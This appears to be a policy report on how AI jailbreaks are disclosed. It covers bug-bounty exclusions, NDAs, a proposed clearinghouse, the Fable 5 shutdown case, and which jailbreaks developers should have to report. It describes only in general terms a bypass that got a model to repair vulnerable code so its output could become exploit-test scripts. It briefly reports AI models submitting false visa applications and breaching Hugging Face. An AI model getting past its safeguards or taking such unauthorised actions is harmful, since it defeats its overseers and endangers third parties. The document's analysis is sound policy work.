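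Other companies mostly exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products* reproduces Google's criteria, which exclude harmful content that users generate in their own sessions but cover prompt injections that affect a victim. In late 2024, Microsoft generally did not pay for attacks whose output only the attacker saw. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that excluded jailbreaks in August 2026.

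Jailbreaks also earn much smaller rewards than security flaws. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, with bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw, more than three times what it pays for a universal biology jailbreak (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. 0DIN gives researchers another option because it accepts jailbreaks of many companies' models, but a criminal buyer could easily outbid it. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell their jailbreaks on the black market.

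### The report that got an automated reply

SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. In its security contact file, the company asks people to email them to its safety team instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that team a report of a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. When he and Gleave published their account ten months later, he had received only an automated response.

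This is the sender's account of a single report, and the safety team may have acted on the report without replying. But he could not tell whether anyone had read it, so he could not agree a publication date or know whether the danger had passed. A short reply such as "we have reproduced this and expect a fix within two weeks" would have let him plan.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits, which discourages developers from documenting risks, also contributes to such silence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support. This evidence does not explain what happened at SpaceXAI, where the cause could just as easily be too few staff to answer messages.

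They also argue that a researcher outside the bounty schemes has no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak to any developer. This is overstated for Anthropic. In its security bounty policy, published in May 2026, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate them. On its Transparency Hub, it gives users a different address for the same purpose. Anthropic doesn't explain in either place how it will assess an emailed jailbreak or when publication would be acceptable, so the sender has little more certainty than Barton-Cooper had.

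### The arguments for secrecy

Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak private until they fix it, since anyone who sees it can use it. That reason can remain after the fix, because the same prompt may still work on another company's model or, like the old DeepSeek jailbreak, on a newer version.

The NDAs go further than this requires. Anthropic's covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who signs either may be unable to tell the public that a safeguard failed a year ago. It is also unclear whether they could warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

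NDAs may also put off the people developers most need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. On Hacker News, critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their work. Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, and only the developers know how many applications they receive.

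Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers under an NDA but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This is a sensible compromise because attackers learn little from hearing that a jailbreak existed, whereas a working prompt can save them months.

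### The arguments for reporting inside the product

Google considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with a model's content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the company directs researchers to the feedback tools in its products instead. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, OpenAI excluded safety problems when it launched its first bounty because they were not discrete bugs that it could fix individually.

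Feedback buttons work well for someone who gets a bad answer by accident. The user does not have to find a security team or know what a jailbreak is, and the company can collect the conversation and model version automatically. A company such as Google can also spot a pattern across thousands of small complaints.

Google's reporting tools work badly for a researcher with a repeatable technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could mark an answer as offensive or unsafe but could not describe the method behind it, and they got no acknowledgement. A separate form for reporting illegal content warned that submitting it did not guarantee any action. A company can accept jailbreak reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for hacking, so Google's objection to bounties doesn't explain why it has no dedicated form.

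### Legal protection for testers

Testing a jailbreak usually means asking a model for things the developer's terms forbid, so the tester could lose their account or, in the worst case, face legal action. Security programmes reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules.

Anthropic's security bounty includes a safe harbour, which offers legal protection to researchers who act in good faith, go no further than necessary to prove a flaw, avoid other people's data and make no threats. But Anthropic alone decides whether someone has met these conditions, and because the bounty excludes jailbreaks, it is unclear whether the safe harbour covers a person who reports one by email. OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biology bounties do not mention legal protection, although applicants accepted into the biology programme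 have permission to test. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, so an independent tester cannot safely assume that any safe harbour applies.

Developers could easily fix this by extending the promise to anyone who tests a jailbreak in good faith and reports it privately. They would still need to limit what testers may collect. A tester needs only a few answers to prove that a technique gets past a biology safeguard, far less than a complete set of instructions for a pathogen.

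### When several developers are affected

A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to report it to each company separately and comply with different terms for each, and some of the companies may have no channel for such reports. Anthropic's security policy promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but a researcher who first submits the jailbreak to a restricted bounty may have agreed not to.

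The CERT Coordination Center can contact all the companies on the researcher's behalf, as it did with the two jailbreaks in its 2025 notice. But X learned of the jailbreaks about a month later than most of the other companies, which left it at most 22 days before publication. The Center also could not make any company respond.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that makes the Center easier to use. It sends reports directly into the Center's process, so a researcher no longer has to work out which companies to contact or how. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage, so it helps more with getting reports to developers than with getting developers to respond.

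Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information of this kind. This can spread a warning quickly among competitors who would otherwise have little reason to help each other. But three of the eight services in the 2025 notice came from DeepSeek, Mistral and the maker of Grok, which were not on the Forum's membership list in June 2026. The agreement would have missed those services even if every member took part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much members use the agreement. Without those figures, nobody outside can tell whether it works.

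A benchmark raises a different problem because it finds weaknesses in many models at once and is meant to publish the comparison. Before publishing the MLCommons results, Maple and colleagues shared preliminary findings with working group members and outside experts. They judged each release by the worst harm that could realistically follow, considering how severe and reversible it would be and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. They also decided not to publish each model's results for each kind of harm until they could give proper margins of error, because a false claim that a model helps with weapons could also do harm.

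Their policy is to give developers a general description of what failed and withhold the test prompts. This stops a developer from training its model to pass the test without making it safer. That policy would be wrong for a jailbreak that attackers could soon find, because the developer needs the exact technique to block it.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. Outside specialists would check dangerous answers. The organisation would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

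This would remove most of the obstacles described above. The statistics might be the most valuable part, since a developer that ignores reports currently faces no public consequences. But an organisation that stored working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves and spies. It should delete technical details once it no longer needs them, and keep weapons-related material on separate systems. Depending on developers for money could also make it reluctant to embarrass them.

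The embargo would need a fixed end date, because waiting for every company to finish would let the slowest one delay publication indefinitely. If a jailbreak affects eight companies, and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within 30 days, all eight will be ready by then only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). When the embargo ends, the clearinghouse could say which companies have fixed the problem and which have not, while still withholding the prompt.

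### What "fixed" can mean

A developer may announce a fix when it has only blocked the prompt in the report. Blocking the prompt is worth doing, especially if it is already public, but developers can easily overestimate how much it helps. A prompt that fails 100 times in a row after the block could still have a 3% success rate, and would then work about 300 times if 10,000 people each tried it once.

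A better fix also blocks variants of the jailbreak. The developer should test it with other wordings and languages, longer conversations, and different harmful requests, and in every product that uses the model. The researcher or another outsider should supply some of the variants after the developer has finished the repair. If engineers train a classifier on 40 variants and then test it on the same 40, a perfect score is weak evidence that it will block the next one an attacker writes. The developer should also keep the tests and repeat them on each new model.

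The safeguards must still let harmless requests through. Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." They warn that developers can make a model resist jailbreaks by training it to recognise what jailbreaks look like, so that it also rejects harmless prompts with the same features.

Anthropic's list of benign security work would be a good starting point for testing whether a repair blocks harmless requests. It includes debugging, installing patches, analysing malware for defence and asking about old vulnerabilities. The developer can send a large set of such requests before and after the repair and compare how many the safeguards block. Suppose users make a million harmless security requests a day, and the repair raises the share wrongly blocked from 2% to 3%. Another 10,000 requests a day would then fail, many of them from people trying to protect their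 own systems. That may be acceptable for a few days while engineers work on a more precise repair, but the developer should publish the increase in wrongly blocked requests when it claims to have fixed the jailbreak.

### What to publish, and when

The researcher should normally publish nothing until the developer has confirmed the jailbreak. Anthropic asks people who report security flaws not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has confirmed the flaw in writing. This is reasonable for a short period, since naming the model and the subject could lead other people to look for the same technique. If the developer never replies, staying silent is much less reasonable, and the researcher should go to the CERT Coordination Center or a government body before considering a public statement.

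Until a confirmed jailbreak is fixed, the people who need to know about it are other affected developers and, if the finding is serious, officials. If criminals are already using the jailbreak, likely victims also need a warning. The warning can describe the attacks they should expect without explaining how to get past the model's safeguards.

After the repair, the researcher can usually name the model and publish the dates, the kind of harm, how often the jailbreak worked, how long the developer took, and the results of the tests on variants and harmless requests. A general account of why the safeguard failed is often safe to publish too, once other affected developers have had time to act. Publishing the complete prompt is rarely necessary. It would do little harm if the jailbreak only makes a homework tutor give away answers, but if the jailbreak obtains help with a biological weapon,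 the prompt and answers should stay with reviewers who can examine them under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped private submissions, which let a researcher prove who found something first without making it public.

Open-weight models don't fit this timetable, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version and ask hosting sites to withdraw the old one, but an attacker has no reason to update, so a researcher who waited for a complete fix would never publish.

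Secrecy also protects less in this case, since a skilled attacker who has the weights may not need a jailbreak. It still hinders novices and gives companies that run the model for customers time to add their own classifiers. The researcher can warn those companies privately, set a short deadline, and then publish the general finding. If the jailbreak helps with weapons, the working prompt should stay private even after the deadline, because downloaded copies will remain vulnerable for as long as anyone keeps them.

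## The Fable 5 case: a jailbreak report that took a model offline

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon told US officials, and less than a day later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. It is unclear from public accounts whether Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure would require. The main dates are well documented, but most of what the public knows about the finding comes from Anthropic and one outside expert Anthropic showed the researchers' paper to.

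### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

Testers had already found weaknesses, including the AISI jailbreak, which CNAS reports worked on agentic tasks within days. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) maintains that thousands of hours of testing, including by AISI and the US government, had produced no universal jailbreak. Both claims can be true if the AISI jailbreak unblocked only a narrow set of requests, but neither source describes what it obtained from the model.

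Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several outlets that named Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the person who raised the alarm. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to damage the launch. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would mean that Amazon did not volunteer the complaint.

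The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

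The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

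### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline and came back last. This order makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who could use the model, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

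The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then the episode had also affected OpenAI, which had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### An export control used against a jailbreak

The first letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows the government to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

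Both were new uses of the law. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

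An export control is also an odd response to a jailbreak, because it restricts users by nationality. The order kept the jailbreak from everyone only because Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign. Otherwise, American criminals could have kept using the unrepaired model. The order was better suited to the narrower aim of keeping the model from foreign intelligence services, although Anthropic already barred access from China.

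Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave its fullest public explanation to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and he said they did not need to.

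Kessler did not describe what the evaluation found. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view on 12 June, its assessment would be a weak basis for the letter. But CAISI may have tested the safeguards later, and even strong safeguards can leave too much risk if the model is dangerous enough. Publishing the evaluation, or a summary of it, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

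### What the researchers obtained

The bug-bounty expert Katie Moussouris read the paper at Anthropic's request and published her own account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

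Anthropic's description is similar. On 12 June, the company described a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the scripts that Moussouris describes as tests of the patches, because a script that checks whether a flaw is gone often has to try to exploit it. A defender runs such a script on their own server, but an attacker could adapt it to target someone else's.

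Some public reports made the finding sound much worse. According to Mayer Brown, they described access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris mentions an unknown flaw in real software. The planted flaws were new to the model, but they were in code that nobody's systems depended on.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

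This is good evidence that the outputs in the paper gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. Known and planted flaws make results easy to check, but they may also be easy to find. To learn whether the technique could unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has, someone would have to try it on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique did not expose any such abilities, but does not say whether it ran that test.

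### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris argues that what the researchers did "is not a guardrail bypass" and that Fable 5 worked as it should. Defenders constantly need to repair code, explain why a repair matters and check that it works, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for them.

Anthropic agrees with Moussouris about the danger but disagrees about the word "jailbreak". It calls the technique a bypass and a borderline case. The researchers got past a safeguard, but only into its safety margin of probably harmless requests, so by Anthropic's terms this was a minor jailbreak. Moussouris's real objection is that the safeguard should never have covered that work.

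News coverage has sometimes failed to distinguish these two points. Fortune (2026) reported that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk, a milder position than her own statement takes.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says Anthropic is not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. Other security professionals joined her in signing an open letter that asked the department to lift the controls. They had not seen the paper, so their letter is evidence that defenders wanted the model back but not of what the researchers found.

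### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version on X that weekend. He wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Politico reported that Amodei had argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

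A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. A fix was not really available that afternoon, since Anthropic announced its repair only on 30 June. Anthropic could have voluntarily paused the model for a day or two while both sides examined the paper, but that would have meant withdrawing a product that a very large number of people used because of a threat that, by its account, nobody had described to it.

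Officials also had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from the weaker models that could do the same work. One told Axios that no other model had passed the level of capability that Mythos set. A better version of the technique might therefore give an attacker access to the most capable hacking system available, which bypassing a weaker model's safeguards would not. That concern is reasonable, but it would apply to any bypass of Fable 5, however minor, and Anthropic expects many of those.

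Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it, and the company's later misuse report recorded no such use. Confirmed use by a Chinese group would have made this an incident and greatly strengthened the case for acting quickly, but no public evidence supports the claim.

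### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's paper more than 99% of the time. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the output that occasionally gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

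When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same flaws. The user may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but it also means that the fix probably did little to keep this ability from attackers. Its main security benefit would be to stop people from building on the technique to unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has.

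The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has promised to reduce these errors but did not publish how much more often they occur, so outsiders cannot judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The model did get worse for them, though by an unknown amount.

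### What Anthropic agreed to report

Anthropic announced several undertakings when it brought the models back. Those that concern information are to:

- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and notify the appropriate government officials;
- share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently;
- give the government its reports on attackers before it publishes them;
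- take part in the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws;
- give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, lists the conditions more briefly. Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report any malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments, which gives them some force even though no statute requires them.

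The two lists cover different things. "Any malicious activity" would include a criminal's use of a trivial jailbreak, but not a researcher's private discovery of a serious one. Anthropic's promise covers such discoveries only if they are "significant", a word the company does not define. Anthropic regarded Amazon's finding as minor, so it could receive an identical report and reasonably conclude that it had nothing to tell the government.

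### A reading on the CJS scale

Anthropic had not yet published its draft severity scale when the government acted. The table is an unofficial, outside assessment of the public facts on the scale's four axes.

| Axis | Reading | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration | Evidence that the technique also works on flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can find |
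| Breadth of capability gain | Low to middling, because it worked on several pieces of code but for one kind of task | Findings from the other companies that called officials, if they involved other kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Middling, because the requests were simple but several manual steps followed | A version that gives a working exploit without those steps |
| Discoverability | Low while Amazon kept it private, high once the press had described it | Very little, since nobody can withdraw the description |

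A capability gain of 0 ends the scoring, so the finding would be informational (CJS-0). That rating could easily change, because even a gain of 1 would bring in the other scores, and discoverability was high within days of the order. The public argument over the jailbreak made it easier to use, though the jailbreak may have added little capability.

Using this scale is also somewhat circular. Anthropic first set out the four criteria in the same announcement where it argued that the finding was minor, and it ran the comparison with other models itself. A laboratory with access to the paper could repeat that comparison and add harder targets. The laboratory should also examine whatever the other five companies reported. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, while CNAS says researchers at several companies jailbroke the model.

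### What observers concluded

Several critics thought the response was out of proportion. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. That seems right, given how often testers find such jailbreaks. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, called the move "simply cartoonish". Moussouris compared it with the export controls on "intrusion software" that governments agreed to in 2013. The wording of those controls accidentally covered the exchange of information about software flaws, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. She also expects foreign and open-weight models, which US controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 within months.

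Others worried more about the precedent. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. European politicians took the shutdown as proof that they could not depend on American models. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In reply to another member, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route.

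The best argument for the government is that it had to act before it knew the facts. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that the technique unlocked Fable 5's full hacking ability. A pause of two or three days would inconvenience users, but a wave of attacks on banks or power companies could do far more harm, so the pause might well be justified. The argument gets weaker as evidence comes in. Anthropic reported on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same work, and officials could have checked this within days of getting the paper. Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days, and nothing the government has made public explains why it took that long.

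CNAS concluded that the government needs a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. CAISI and the NSA would test each jailbreak and its variants on other companies' models and share the results across the government. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. CNAS acknowledged that officials would still have to make the decision themselves, but they would have a reliable account of the threat.

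In June, the most useful step would have been the test on other models, because officials could have learned, independently of Anthropic, whether those models produced outputs similar to Amazon's. Testing variants would have addressed the harder question of whether the technique could do more than Amazon had shown. The process would still need a rule for what happens while the tests run, since Amazon called on a Thursday night and the government acted by Friday evening. A temporary restriction that expires after a few days unless the test results justify extending it would have suited this case.

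### The official process since June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates two voluntary arrangements that are easy to mistake for a process for handling jailbreaks.

One is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July. It passes selected reports to the CERT Coordination Center's existing platform, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability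 clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that some experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse would have had little role in handling Amazon's report, because it deals with software flaws and the order does not mention jailbreaks. The flaws in the paper were either public or planted by the researchers, so there was nothing new to patch. Like the CVE Program's pilot, Gold Eagle could handle a flaw that a jailbroken model found in other software, but it has no stated role in handling the jailbreak itself. The CERT Coordination Center has published a notice about jailbreaks, so part of the system could handle them if the government chose to include them.

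The other arrangement lets developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Under the order, this part does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government required a licence for Fable 5 under export law, which the order does not change. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

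The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews but would not reveal its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). People briefed on the framework said that it covers only closed models and assigns the review to various officials instead of one office (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework had no way for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. Nobody outside the process can tell whether it contains a procedure for jailbreaks.

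Attention then moved to models that cause harm without a jailbreak. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. It does not include CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Days later Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 false visa applications during testing. The Force responded that companies must report incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". It did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

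That demand covers incidents, and a jailbreak that only a researcher has used may not count as one. Its legal basis is doubtful even for incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their models break out and attack other systems. The leading American developers have signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. But no public federal document yet specifies who should receive a report like Amazon's, who should test it, or how serious the reported jailbreak must be before the government restricts a model.

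## Deciding which jailbreaks should be reportable

Several groups could now write the missing rule on which jailbreaks developers must report. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The Force's interests include jailbreaks, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could also adopt a rule for its members without waiting for the government.

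Anyone writing a reporting rule for jailbreaks has little to copy when choosing which event triggers a report. Voluntary federal guidance from October covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do. Hoefer explains that actions directed by an attacker do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also leaves out attacks by outsiders.

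### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success | Every jailbreak that a developer confirms | Only what nobody notices | A flood of trivial reports |
| Universal jailbreaks only | Techniques that unblock a wide range of requests | A narrow jailbreak with one catastrophic output | Testing each technique on a broad set of requests |
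| A severity threshold | Dangerous jailbreaks, broad or narrow, before anyone uses them | Jailbreaks that the rater underestimates | Expert time, and disputes over ratings |
| Evidence of use by attackers | Crimes and near misses | Jailbreaks that only researchers know, and use that the developer cannot see | Storing and searching users' conversations |
| Actual harm | Cases with identifiable victims | Everything before the first victim, and harm that nobody traces to a model | Very little for developers, but possibly a great deal for the victims |

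Requiring developers to report every successful jailbreak would spare them from judging how serious each one is. But they would have to file the same report when a pupil tricks an AI maths tutor into giving full solutions as when a researcher gets a model to give instructions for a nerve agent.

A rule limited to universal jailbreaks would exclude the pupil, but reporting would then depend on how many requests a jailbreak works on, when the output may matter more. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of requests in one area. If the rule used that definition, a developer could avoid having to report a jailbreak by adjusting its classifier so that the jailbreak's success rate fell from 80% to 70%, a difference an attacker would barely notice.

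Evidence of use is a better trigger for finding victims. It would have covered the 2025 espionage campaign and the group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software. But a developer that stores few conversations, or seldom searches them, will find little to report.

The existing state laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, and they have already failed to cover a serious event. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. A jailbreak with similar consequences would probably not meet it either.

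Of the five thresholds, only a severity threshold would cover a dangerous jailbreak found by a researcher, however narrow, without also covering every jailbreak that just makes a chatbot swear. But it depends on someone rating the jailbreak correctly, which is often difficult, and the developer has reasons not to do so.

### How many reports there would be

Participants in Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests have held 8.5 million conversations with AI models across 19 contests since September 2024. If 1% of those conversations contained a successful jailbreak, a rule that every success must be reported would have produced 85,000 reports, or about 38,000 a year. Databases had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, one company's contests would add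 more than a third to a workload that security teams already struggle with.

The 1% assumption is probably too low. The November 2026 contest produced 157,308 successes, and Gray Swan (2025) counted another 62,000 in a contest it ran with AISI. If each success came from a separate conversation, these would make up 2.6% of all 8.5 million conversations. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%, which would mean 340,000 reports in total, or about 150,000 a year. Some of these successes were prompt injections, so a rule about jailbreaks would not cover them all.

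Contest participants try much harder to jailbreak models than ordinary users do, but there are far more ordinary users. If a popular service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 contains a successful jailbreak, the service would have to file 1,000 reports a day to report every one.

Reading just the 85,000 contest reports, at half an hour each, would take 42,500 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 24 people. Reviewers would spend most of that time on repeats of the same few techniques.

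The table shows how the total changes if the rule counts each technique once or sets a severity threshold. It assumes that each technique accounts for 50 successes and that severity ratings are distributed the same way for techniques and successes. The percentages are invented for illustration, since nobody has published a distribution of ratings on the CJS scale.

| Jailbreaks covered | Assumed share | Reports, counting every success | Reports, counting each technique once |
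|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 85,000 | 1,700 |
| CJS-1 (low) and above | 40% | 34,000 | 680 |
| CJS-2 (medium) and above | 15% | 12,750 | 255 |
| CJS-3 (high) and above | 5% | 4,250 | 85 |
| CJS-4 (critical) | 1% | 850 | 17 |

Counting by technique reduces the total by a factor of 50, and counting only techniques rated CJS-3 or above reduces it by another factor of 20. One expert could spend two days on each of the remaining 85 reports and finish within a year. Even if 4% of conversations contained a success and 10% of techniques were rated CJS-3 or above, there would be 680 reports, or about 300 a year.

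The number of successful jailbreaks is therefore a good argument against reporting all of them, but a weak argument against a severity threshold. Under a threshold, developers would have to rate all 1,700 techniques to find the 85, but they have to do much of that work anyway to decide what to repair first.

### What a duty to report could achieve

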